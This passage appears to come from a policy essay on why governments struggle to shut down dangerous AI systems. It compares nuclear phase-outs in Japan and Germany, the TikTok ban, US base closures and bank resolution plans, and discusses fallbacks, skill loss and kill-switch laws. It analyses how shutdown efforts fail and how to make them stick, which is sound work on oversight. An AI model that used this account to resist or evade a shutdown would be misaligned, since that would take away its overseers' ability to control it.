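| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923 | 1973 | 27 (15%) |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | 1997 | 251 (59%) |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created from 1933 to 1936 | 2007 | 47 (75%) |

Published versions of these figures differ. Lewis's article gives 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis also says Kaufman found that 27 of 421 agencies ended, but that total includes 246 agencies that did not yet exist in 1923.

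The results differ mainly because Kaufman looked at only two dates. An agency that Roosevelt created in 1935 and abolished in 1943 would be on neither of Kaufman's lists. Many agencies were similarly short-lived, with 54% of those that Boin and colleagues studied lasting 12 years or less. Most of Kaufman's agencies had also already survived their early years, and many carried out core functions of the state. Kaufman admitted that the sample favoured survivors.

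The studies also define an ending differently. Kaufman counted an agency as ended only if it disappeared completely. Lewis counted one as ended if its name, location and functions had changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a new board to do the remaining work. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, cites a larger study of 2,245 changes to federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Only 14% of the changes were outright terminations, while in 49% another body succeeded the old one.

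Governments therefore often shut down an organisation but much less often end the service it provides. Suspending one AI model while its rivals keep running is like shutting down an organisation, and a general halt is like ending the service.

Lewis also estimated that an agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office at its creation. If 3% of agencies ended each year under a president from the same party, 5% would end under one from a different party. Over a four-year term, about 11% and 19% would end. The risk was also about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget, a rough sign of its size, made little clear difference.

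Politics may matter more than bad performance when governments decide what to shut down. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be ended. If AI is similar, an official's chance of getting a system turned off might depend more on whether the government is sympathetic than on how strong the evidence is.

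Party politics only partly explains which agencies survive. Democrats abolished 83% of the Roosevelt agencies that ended, although Roosevelt was a Democrat himself. Some were emergency relief bodies that nobody expected to last. Organised defenders can also save an agency. In the 1990s, Congress eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised only Congress, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived a similar attack with the help of an active network of supporters.

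Few of these agencies were as hard to do without as a power station, however, and most closed for reasons unrelated to danger.

### Japan's reactors stopped one at a time

Before March 2011, Japan had 54 nuclear reactors, which produced about 30% of its electricity. That month a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and fourteen months later no reactor in the country was running.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's reactors stopped one by one for their regular mandatory inspections and stayed off, though the government never ordered the whole fleet to close. IEEE Spectrum (2012) reported that the government required stress tests, which simulate extreme earthquakes and floods, before reactors could restart. Two restarted in July 2012 and ran until September 2013. Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years, until August 2015, according to Nippon.com's *Japan’s Nuclear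 Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

The owners of an idle reactor needed both the national government and local leaders to approve turning it back on, whereas people who want to keep a system running usually only have to prevent a decision to turn it off.

The defenders of nuclear power were powerful and won some early victories. In September 2012, a government council recommended ending nuclear power by 2040. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, called the plan irresponsible. The cabinet broadly approved the plan, then four days later reduced it to "a reference document", according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. The pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party won the election that December. The association, which represents the nuclear industry, thinks the phase-out policy helped to bring down the previous government, but voters had other reasons to be unhappy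 with that government.

Eight years after that election, only six reactors were operating. Koppenborg (2021) argues in *Nuclear Restart Politics* that the pro-nuclear coalition still set the country's energy goals but had lost control over carrying them out. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, had to approve each restart, and many more citizens were suing to keep reactors off. The University of Munich's Japan-Zentrum, in a summary of Koppenborg's research, adds that the regulator's safety demands raised costs and caused a rift among nuclear power's defenders.

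Japan could manage without its reactors because it could burn more imported gas, coal and oil. The extra fuel cost about ¥3.6 trillion in the year to March 2014, or roughly ¥28,000 ($275) per person. Japan still had electricity, so when Keidanren and two other business lobbies demanded an early restart, they were arguing more about expense than survival.

Japan's shutdown of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident may have caused some deaths. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, found that higher electricity prices led people to use less energy, which increased deaths in very cold weather. In a shorter version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, they estimate that within four years these deaths probably outnumbered those from the accident. For the accident, they count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and cite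 a projection of 130 from radiation.

The estimate is uncertain because it extends their results to the whole country. It also compares the shutdown with an accident that had already happened, so turning off the other reactors could not have prevented it. To judge whether the shutdown was a mistake, we would need to compare the extra deaths with the deaths from future accidents that it prevented, and nobody knows how many it prevented.

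The study is still a useful warning that some people harmed by a shutdown may not be heard. Keidanren could calculate its members' losses and present them to a minister, but nobody could identify which elderly people had died because they turned down the heating, so their families could not organize as a group. If a hospital lost an AI system that triaged patients, the people harmed by slower treatment might be just as hard to identify.

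Japan has partly reversed its nuclear shutdown. By April 2026, it had restarted 15 of its 33 usable reactors, which account for 14.6 of 33.1 gigawatts of capacity, according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry forum. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026) puts nuclear power's share of Japanese electricity at 9% in 2024.

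High bills, dependence on foreign gas and the expected demand from AI data centres have strengthened the case for restarting more of Japan's nuclear reactors. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reports that the Tokyo utility TEPCO charges at least 10% more than two western utilities that have restarted more reactors. Before Niigata's governor approved TEPCO's first restart in November 2025, the national government promised to pay for evacuation routes, and TEPCO offered ¥100 billion for local businesses and jobs, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025). These payments rewarded people for accepting the return of something dangerous, rather than compensating those who lost from the closure, as we might have expected.

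Safety concerns still sometimes keep reactors shut down. In September 2026, Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after a scandal over falsified earthquake data.

### Germany set a date and paid the owners

Fukushima also led Germany to close its reactors, although the accident was 9,000 kilometres away. Germany's 17 reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Eight closed in 2011, and the government required the others to close by the end of 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*.

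DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout* recounts that Gerhard Schröder began a phase-out of nuclear power in 2002 after negotiating with the operators, and that Angela Merkel announced in 2010 that she would undo it. She changed her mind after Fukushima. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement with decades of experience, so the operators faced organized opposition rather than the scattered, passive public that Olson's theory would predict.

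The four operators fought in the courts for years. In November 2020, Germany's highest court ruled that the law's compensation clauses were unconstitutional, but the ruling left the phase-out and its timetable untouched, according to Clean Energy Wire. In March 2021, the government agreed to pay the operators €2.4 billion, about €29 for each person in Germany. Vattenfall, which is owned by the Swedish state, got €1.42 billion. It had reportedly sought almost €4.7 billion from an international tribunal, according to Greentech Media.

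Eleven of the 17 reactors had already closed by the time of the settlement, so compensation is probably not why the closures went ahead. But the prospect of money gave the operators something to pursue besides keeping their reactors on, and the settlement ended the lawsuits for only €29 per person. A developer whose AI model was suspended might accept a similar deal, but users like those who wanted GPT-4o back probably would not.

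Germany replaced the lost electricity with a mixture of renewables, coal, gas and trade with its neighbours. The phase-out came under most pressure in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies after invading Ukraine. The government could have used the crisis to abandon the phase-out, and many conservatives wanted it to keep the option of nuclear power. It kept the last three reactors running through the winter and closed them on 15 April 2023, a delay of only three and a half months after a wait of nearly twelve years.

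Some German leaders now regret the closures, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called a "serious strategic mistake" (Bertelsmann Foundation). Yet in April 2026 the country's leaders still described the nuclear exit as final. Serrao (2026), who visited a plant that crews were dismantling for *Can Germany restart its nuclear program?*, doubted that the exit was as certain as they claimed. But each month of demolition makes restarting the old reactors more expensive. In the American Nuclear Society's *Germany election brings nuclear power back into spotlight*, Jens Spahn, a senior conservative, talked instead about a future generation of small reactors.

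### TikTok went dark for less than a day

In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the video app's US business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. TikTok had about 170 million American users. The House approved the measure by 360 votes to 58. The Senate passed it by 79 to 18, in a package that also included aid for Ukraine and Israel.

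In March 2024, TikTok sent many of its users a message urging them to call Congress to oppose the bill, and they flooded congressional offices with calls. A House committee approved the bill the same day, 50 to 0. Some members said the campaign had shown how easily the company could mobilise Americans for its own purposes. An AI developer that used its chatbot to organise users against a suspension might provoke the same reaction.

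TikTok also lost in court when the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The app went dark the next evening and came back around midday on 19 January, after Donald Trump, who would become president on 20 January, promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google waited until 13 February to put it back in their stores. The law allowed penalties of $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users, so relying on Trump's promise was risky.

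Trump then postponed enforcement five times. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way, but few people had both a reason and a legal right to make him enforce it. The delay lasted a year. In January 2026, a group of mostly American and allied investors took control of TikTok's US business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020. By the 2024 election he had changed his mind, and he later credited the app with helping him win young voters. One of ByteDance's largest American investors was also a leading Republican donor. We can't tell how much either of these mattered, or whether Trump simply preferred a sale to a ban. But the voters and the donor both gave him reasons to protect the app, while the people the law was meant to protect had no visible injury to complain about.

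The government's case against TikTok rested on what China might do with Americans' data or with the videos they saw, and much of the evidence was secret. In Pew Research Center polls, public support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024. People who only watched videos could switch to Instagram or YouTube, which also offered short ones. People who made their living on TikTok had more to lose, because they could not take their followers with them.

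Legislators could say that the law worked in the end, because their aim was to change TikTok's owner. That remedy suited a danger that came from ownership, but if an AI model were dangerous because of how it was trained, a new owner would have the same dangerous model.

### Closing military bases from a single list

Towns near American military bases have strong reasons to fight closures. A base may support most of a town's businesses, while the savings from closing it are spread across all taxpayers. After Congress tightened the rules for closures in 1977, the Pentagon closed no major bases for about a decade.

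In 1988, Congress got around its own resistance to closing military bases by having an independent commission choose which ones to close. Under the process it adopted in 1990, the Defense Department proposed a list of closures and the commission could change it. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of them.

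Suppose the list closes 30 bases, each in a different district. If the House voted on each base separately, the member who represented it could trade favours with colleagues, who would lose little by sparing one base. All 30 might survive. But the House votes on the whole list at once, so the 30 members need 188 others to reach a majority of 218. Those others have just learned that their own bases are safe, and if they reject the list, the next one might include those bases. Even if the 30 members won, the president could veto the resolution rejecting the list, and they would then need two-thirds of both houses.

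The procedure closed 97 major bases in its first four rounds, from 1988 to 1995. In 2005, the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the fifth list. Local defenders could still save a base by persuading the commission, which that year took the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, off the list. But they had to argue about the base's military value rather than offer votes in exchange for keeping it open.

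Towns that lost a base received federal grants for planning, and many got the land for airports, housing or business parks. The Pentagon could move most of the units to other bases, so the country lost little military capacity. The closures sometimes saved less than hoped. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the 2005 round cost about $35 billion to carry out, compared with the expected $21 billion.

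Legislators could not save their bases under this procedure, so they stopped using it. The Pentagon asked for another round of closures several times in the 2010s, and Congress refused every time.

### How far AI systems resemble these cases

| What the government tried to close | Main defenders | Substitute | Visible harm | Who was compensated | Did it stay closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's reactors | Utilities, business federations, the ruling party | Imported gas, coal and oil | Yes, at home | Host areas, in return for restarts | Partly: 15 of 54 have restarted |
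| Germany's reactors | Four operators, later many conservatives | Renewables, coal, gas, trade | Yes, but abroad | The operators | Yes |
| TikTok | The company, its users, investors, President Trump | Other video apps | No | Nobody, though ByteDance was paid for its stake | No |
| US military bases | Towns and their members of Congress | Other bases | No | Towns, with grants and land | Yes |

Good substitutes were not enough to keep something closed, because TikTok was the easiest of the four to replace and the only one that didn't stay closed at all. Visible harm helped close the reactors, but Congress also closed bases that had harmed nobody. The cases differ more in what happened if politicians did nothing. An idle Japanese reactor stayed idle and a base on the list closed, whereas TikTok stayed on as long as the president did not act against it. Four cases can't prove that this difference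 was decisive, particularly since Trump went out of his way to help TikTok.

The suspension of Fable 5 was more like the Japanese shutdown, because the model stayed off until officials decided otherwise. But the Commerce Department could lift its order in a day, while a Japanese utility needed the consent of a regulator, ministers and a governor.

AI systems share several features with these cases. Shutting one down would concentrate losses on its developer, as closing a nuclear plant does on its operator or closing a military base does on the nearby town. Customers can often switch to an alternative, though they lose something by switching. The harm that prompts the shutdown may be predicted, as with TikTok, or may already have happened elsewhere, as with Germany's nuclear plants.

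The comparison is weaker on speed. Japan took more than four decades to build its nuclear industry, and Germany allowed almost twelve years to close its own. AI systems can become part of people's work within months. This leaves less time for dependence to become entrenched, but also less time to plan, and an official facing a dangerous model may have only hours to act. Japan also had gas and coal plants that it could run harder. After a general halt to AI systems, the equivalent would be staff who still knew how to do the work without AI, and there might not be enough of them.

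Software is also easier to bring back than a reactor or a base. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the day after the government lifted its controls. Quick restoration makes a mistaken suspension less harmful, but it also gives a model's defenders a reason to keep fighting. German operators had no hope of a quick restart once crews had started cutting up their reactors. A government could remove that hope for a model by ordering its developer to delete the weights, but then it could not reverse a mistaken suspension.

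Closure is even less certain to work on an open AI model, because copies that people had already downloaded would keep working. Nuclear power stations can't be copied this way, and TikTok's app was useless while the company's servers were off, even though users still had it on their phones.

A government that ordered a general halt to AI while foreign rivals kept their systems running would also have a much harder case to make. Germany's reactor closures raised worries about industrial competitiveness but did not give another country a military advantage. The United States closed most of its surplus bases while the Soviet Union was collapsing or had just collapsed, when it was easy to argue that the country no longer needed them. Rivalry with China was the main argument for banning TikTok, but Fable 5's defenders cited the same rivalry as a reason to turn the model back on.

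## Keeping shutdown affordable by preparing for it

An official who has to act quickly can't wait while hospitals and banks find replacements for a dangerous AI system. A third view is that organisations can do most of the work of replacing a system beforehand, without knowing which one they will lose. People who take this view accept that dependence on AI gives some groups good reason to resist a shutdown, but expect those groups to resist less if they have less to lose.

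Steve Newman ends his Second Thoughts essay about OpenAI's board by proposing six measures. An independent body, probably part of government, should have the authority to shut down an AI system and clear criteria for when to do so. Engineers should build systems they can turn off everywhere at once, and practise doing it. Organisations should keep advanced AI out of critical systems, and the economy should not rely too heavily on one AI design.

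Most of these measures help whoever orders the shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* focuses more on the people who would have to manage without the system. It argues that independent fallbacks, staff who still know the work, and tested changeover procedures would reduce the harm from an interruption.

### What preparation could save

The company in the earlier example used an AI service worth $100 million a year. It lost $25 million in the first year of a suspension and $75 million in the first year of a general halt. Suppose it now pays $2 million a year to keep a second developer's model connected, tested and approved, which cuts its switching cost from $15 million to $3 million.

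Its staff also do a fifth of the work without AI. Because this keeps them in practice, working entirely without AI would be worth $60 million a year instead of $40 million, and switching would cost $5 million instead of $15 million. Keeping them in practice costs the company $8 million a year, a fifth of the difference between $100 million and $60 million.

| What stops | First-year loss if unprepared | First-year loss if prepared | Yearly cost of preparing |
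|---|---|---|---|
| One system | $25 million | $13 million | $2 million |
| Every similar system | $75 million | $45 million | $8 million |

The second supplier roughly halves the loss from a suspension. The Pentagon's Emil Michael wanted more than one supplier for similar reasons. But two suppliers can fail together if they share a cloud provider or a communications network. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the same warning about backups in general.

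A customer may not know what its suppliers have in common. In a June 2026 debate published in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah said that Amazon and Microsoft held 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. She had asked for seven years how much the British government depended on them, and found that it did not keep track.

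An exit plan lists everything that uses a model, what would replace it and who would do the work. Some of the Pentagon's contractors could not tell whether their software contained Claude. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* recommends that financial firms map these dependencies in advance, so that they can turn off one dangerous system without disabling everything connected to it.

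A fallback matters most in the first hours. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee imagines a bank customer abroad who is checking a suspicious transaction with an AI assistant when the model behind it goes offline. If the bank had staff ready to take over, the customer would lose only a few minutes. The bank could also keep its older fraud checks as a fallback, since they follow fixed rules and probably wouldn't be covered by a halt aimed at advanced AI.

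### Keeping the skill to work without AI

Manual fallbacks need people who can still do the work. *The enrichment paradox*, which models how people lose skills to AI, also estimates how much practice would preserve them. Its main equation is

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people hand to AI. People learn from the work they still do at a rate set by α, and forget at a rate set by β as they hand work over. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's skill, K, is above their own and when other people are delegating.

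The researchers simulated 100 people following these rules. Human skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's skill was below 0.80, but was 0.59 when the AI's skill reached 0.85 and 0.16 when it reached 0.90. The researchers therefore put the threshold for a collapse in human skill at an AI skill of about 0.85. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, according to their comparison of AI and expert scores on four tests.

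They then made the simulated people do some of their work without AI whose skill was 0.90:

| Share of work done without AI | Human skill remaining |
|---|---|
| No required practice | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper emphasises that practising 20% of the time preserves 92% more skill (0.305 rather than 0.159), but people would still have lost about 70% of full skill. The paper treats 0.5 as the level needed for resilience, and only the 40% rule reached it. A hospital that adopted one AI-free day a week because of this model might find that its staff still couldn't cope without the AI.

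These results come from a model, and the data behind it don't test the threshold. The researchers set the forgetting rate using four studies of students, doctors, pilots and people who navigate by GPS, but took only one figure from each study. With one adjustable rate and only one figure to match, the model was bound to fit.

They also fitted the skill equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Countries with higher internet use tended to have steeper declines, and the model explained about 95% of the variation in scores. But internet use is a crude stand-in for delegating work to AI. The researchers accept that they can't show internet use caused the declines, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

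The study of doctors is more directly relevant to a hospital. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After about three months of working with AI, their detection rate without it was 21% lower than before. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so something else may have contributed. If AI was the cause, a fallback that relies on people can deteriorate within months, even when those people are experts.

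Required practice has a precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. A hospital could also keep a small team that always works without AI and can train the others after a shutdown. This would probably cost less than making everyone practise, but the team might be too small for the first night of a shutdown.

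### Deciding before the emergency

Newman compares the independent decision-maker to a range safety officer, who decides when to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. The officer doesn't work for the people who built the rocket, and everyone knows beforehand that the rocket may be destroyed. Congress used a similar idea when it let a commission choose which military bases to close. Independence would make a hospital's complaints less likely to prevent a shutdown, though it would not reduce the hospital's losses.

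Criteria that everyone has agreed on beforehand also make a shutdown order easier to defend. An official could say that a system had crossed a known limit, and companies would have had a chance to object to the limit before they knew whose product it would affect. Newman admits that such criteria will be hard to write. A new model might be dangerous in a way that nobody had listed, so officials would still need some freedom to act outside the criteria.

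Rehearsals can reveal forgotten copies of a system. Newman points out that turning off GPT-4 in 2023 would have meant stopping ChatGPT, several services for developers, and internal experiments that perhaps nobody had catalogued. Microsoft also ran its own copies. A-Team Insight adds that financial systems often move their work to another location when one data centre fails. This protects customers from ordinary breakdowns, but it could keep a dangerous system running after an official thought it was off.

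A rehearsal that interrupts the service would also test the fallbacks and give staff some practice. In the skill-loss model, making AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised human skill from 0.127 to 0.346. No hospital would accept outages that frequent, but an outage of a few hours each month could still show whether staff can find the paper forms.

Newman's proposal to keep advanced AI out of critical systems would prevent the most harmful kind of dependence, but it would also give up benefits where they may be greatest. If an AI system detected patients' decline earlier than nurses did, banning it would mean more deaths every year in exchange for making a rare shutdown easier. Requiring the hospital to have a fallback seems better, provided the fallback works.

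### Stopping new training while existing models run

The pause in development that Barnett recommends in *The Closing Window* would avoid most of these losses, because existing models would keep running. It would prohibit only training runs above a set amount of computing power.

Halting the training of new models would also be easier to enforce than shutting down existing ones. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while a few chips can be enough to run it. As long as no existing model was catastrophically dangerous, governments would need to watch only large clusters of chips.

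A limit on training becomes far less useful once somebody trains such a model. Governments would then have to control who ran it, including on small clusters. The developer might agree to delete it, but Barnett notes that nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A limit on training is therefore a way to avoid needing a shutdown, and it would do little for an official who already has a dangerous system running in hospitals.

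### What the law provides

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls the practical effectiveness of such measures debatable. A hospital that uses an AI system to sort its patients would still need another way to sort them after halting it.

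EU banking law does more to prepare customers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank to have a documented and tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports an important part of its work, without disrupting its own customers. The bank must identify alternatives and plan how to transfer its data to another company or back to its own systems.

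DORA also lets supervisors, as a last resort, order banks to stop using a supplier the supervisors have designated as critical, but they must give the banks time to carry out their exit plans. This law comes closest to the third view because it combines a power to stop a service with a duty to prepare for the stop. However, the first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and left out OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank can also satisfy the exit-plan rule by planning to move to another AI company, which would be useless in a general halt.

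In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down promptly and to describe in advance when they would do so. When shutting a model down, a developer would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That clause was sensible, but it could have given a reluctant developer an excuse to delay. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

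In 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs, from both main parties and others, sponsored it, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The amendment would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in a catastrophic emergency. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

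The amendment therefore included rehearsals and criteria, though it left the decision to a minister rather than an independent body. It did not require hospitals or banks to have a fallback. A-Team Insight warns that closing a data centre could also stop trading, payments and other services unrelated to the emergency. A minister might then have had to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and causing much of the disruption that the power was supposed to prevent.

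MPs debated the bill on 16 June but did not vote on Sobel's amendment, which was not among the three listed in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September, and the government rejected it on the 11th. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

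Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made much the same objection, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The objection is strong if the danger is a superintelligent system in an American data centre, but much weaker if a system is giving British hospitals bad advice, because turning it off in Britain would protect British patients whatever happened abroad.

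On 19 October, the government tabled its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that reporting a near miss would still be voluntary. MPs were debating the bill again in late November. The new clause might help officials notice that a system was dangerous, but they would still need a power to turn it off.

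In December 2026, the news site Transformer described three US proposals besides the AI Kill Switch Act: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Blocking a model before release avoids most of the political problem, since no hospital or bank relies on it yet. None of the three had become law by 4 December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

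### What happened to the banks' plans

Large banks have had to plan for their own failure since the 2008 crisis, so their experience can show whether such plans work in a real emergency. A *resolution plan* explains how regulators could deal with a failing bank while keeping its payments and deposits working. US regulators rejected the plans of five of the largest American banks in April 2016. When Wells Fargo still hadn't fixed its plan by December, they restricted its expansion.

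Many plans rely on making investors pay. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and debts of $92 billion, including $10 billion of special bonds. It then loses $12 billion, so its assets of $88 billion no longer cover its debts. Regulators cancel the old shares and turn the special bonds into new ones. The bank now owes $82 billion, which is $6 billion less than its assets, so it can open on Monday without its depositors losing any money.

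Swiss authorities had a plan like this for Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks. It would have cancelled the bank's shares and used about 73 billion francs of its bonds to rebuild its capital. Customers withdrew about 138 billion francs in the last three months of 2022, and a new run began in March 2023. Instead of using the plan, the government announced on 19 March that UBS, a rival bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The state offered to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteed emergency loans from the central bank.

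Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterwards that following the plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage. No country had used such a plan on a bank of such global importance, and investors were already nervous because Silicon Valley Bank had failed nine days earlier. A merger gave the bank a strong new owner before trading began on Monday. Later that year, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial rules, concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative.

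If the Board was right, the officials had a usable plan and still preferred the merger because it frightened them less, so good preparation was not enough. The merger also left Switzerland with one giant bank, whose balance sheet was about twice the size of the country's economy, and no domestic rival large enough to rescue it.

An official with a dangerous AI model could not solve the problem by arranging a sale to a rival, as the Swiss did with Credit Suisse, because the model would be just as dangerous under its new owner. Without that option, the official might have to use the shutdown plan, or might be more tempted to back down. Rehearsals could help. The Swiss were worried partly because nobody had tried their plan on a bank like Credit Suisse, but a hospital can turn off its AI system for an afternoon and see what happens.

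Banking also has a more encouraging case. In June 2017, EU authorities decided that Spain's Banco Popular was failing and sold it overnight to Santander for one euro. Shareholders and holders of its riskiest bonds lost everything, but the branches opened the next morning. The authorities did depart from their plan, which had relied on converting bonds into shares. The preparation may have helped mainly by giving them legal powers and a good knowledge of the bank.

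### Who would pay to be ready

Preparing for shutdown works against the interests of the companies that sell AI. A developer earns more from customers who can't easily leave, and developers already sell products that make leaving harder. A customer may also accept a long contract with one supplier in return for a lower price. Onwurah's committee heard a proposal to require the government to hold new competitions for its largest or riskiest cloud contracts, which would break this dependence on one supplier but give every department involved more work.

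Exemptions can discourage institutions from preparing for a shutdown. The Pentagon considered exempting units that had "no viable alternative" to Claude, so a unit that had paid for a second system would have had a weaker claim than one that hadn't. If hospitals expected the same exemption, they could avoid both the shutdown and the cost of a fallback. A regulator could remove this incentive by requiring hospitals to have a tested fallback before they start using AI for critical work.

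Customers have weak financial reasons to prepare voluntarily. In the example above, the second supplier costs $2 million a year and saves $12 million in a suspension, so it pays for itself only if suspensions happen more than once every six years. Manual practice costs $8 million a year and saves $30 million in the first year of a general halt. To justify that expense, a company would have to expect a general halt about every four years, unless the halts lasted much longer than a year.

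Manual practice also matters most in a general halt, when a second AI supplier would be off too. For the 1,000 smaller firms in the earlier example, the same practice would cut the cost of a general halt from $15 billion to $9 billion. An official could then justify the halt at a 0.9% risk of a $1 trillion disaster instead of 1.5%. But the firms would together spend $1.6 billion a year on practice. If the chance of a halt was 1% a year, they would save an average of only $60 million a year in first-year losses.

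The better argument for paying is that preparation might change what officials do. Suppose each year there is a 1% chance of a system appearing that will do $1 trillion of damage unless somebody stops it. If preparation made officials 20 percentage points more likely to stop it in time, it would prevent an average of $2 billion of damage a year, more than the practice costs. But nobody knows whether the effect would be 20 points or two, and at two points the practice would cost far more than it saved.

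The public would receive most of that benefit while the firms paid for the preparation, so Olson's theory predicts that firms would lobby against the requirement, just as they would against a shutdown. A government could reduce the cost by applying the rule only to hospitals, banks and other organisations whose failure would hurt many outsiders. Exempt firms would save money but have as much reason as before to fight a general halt.
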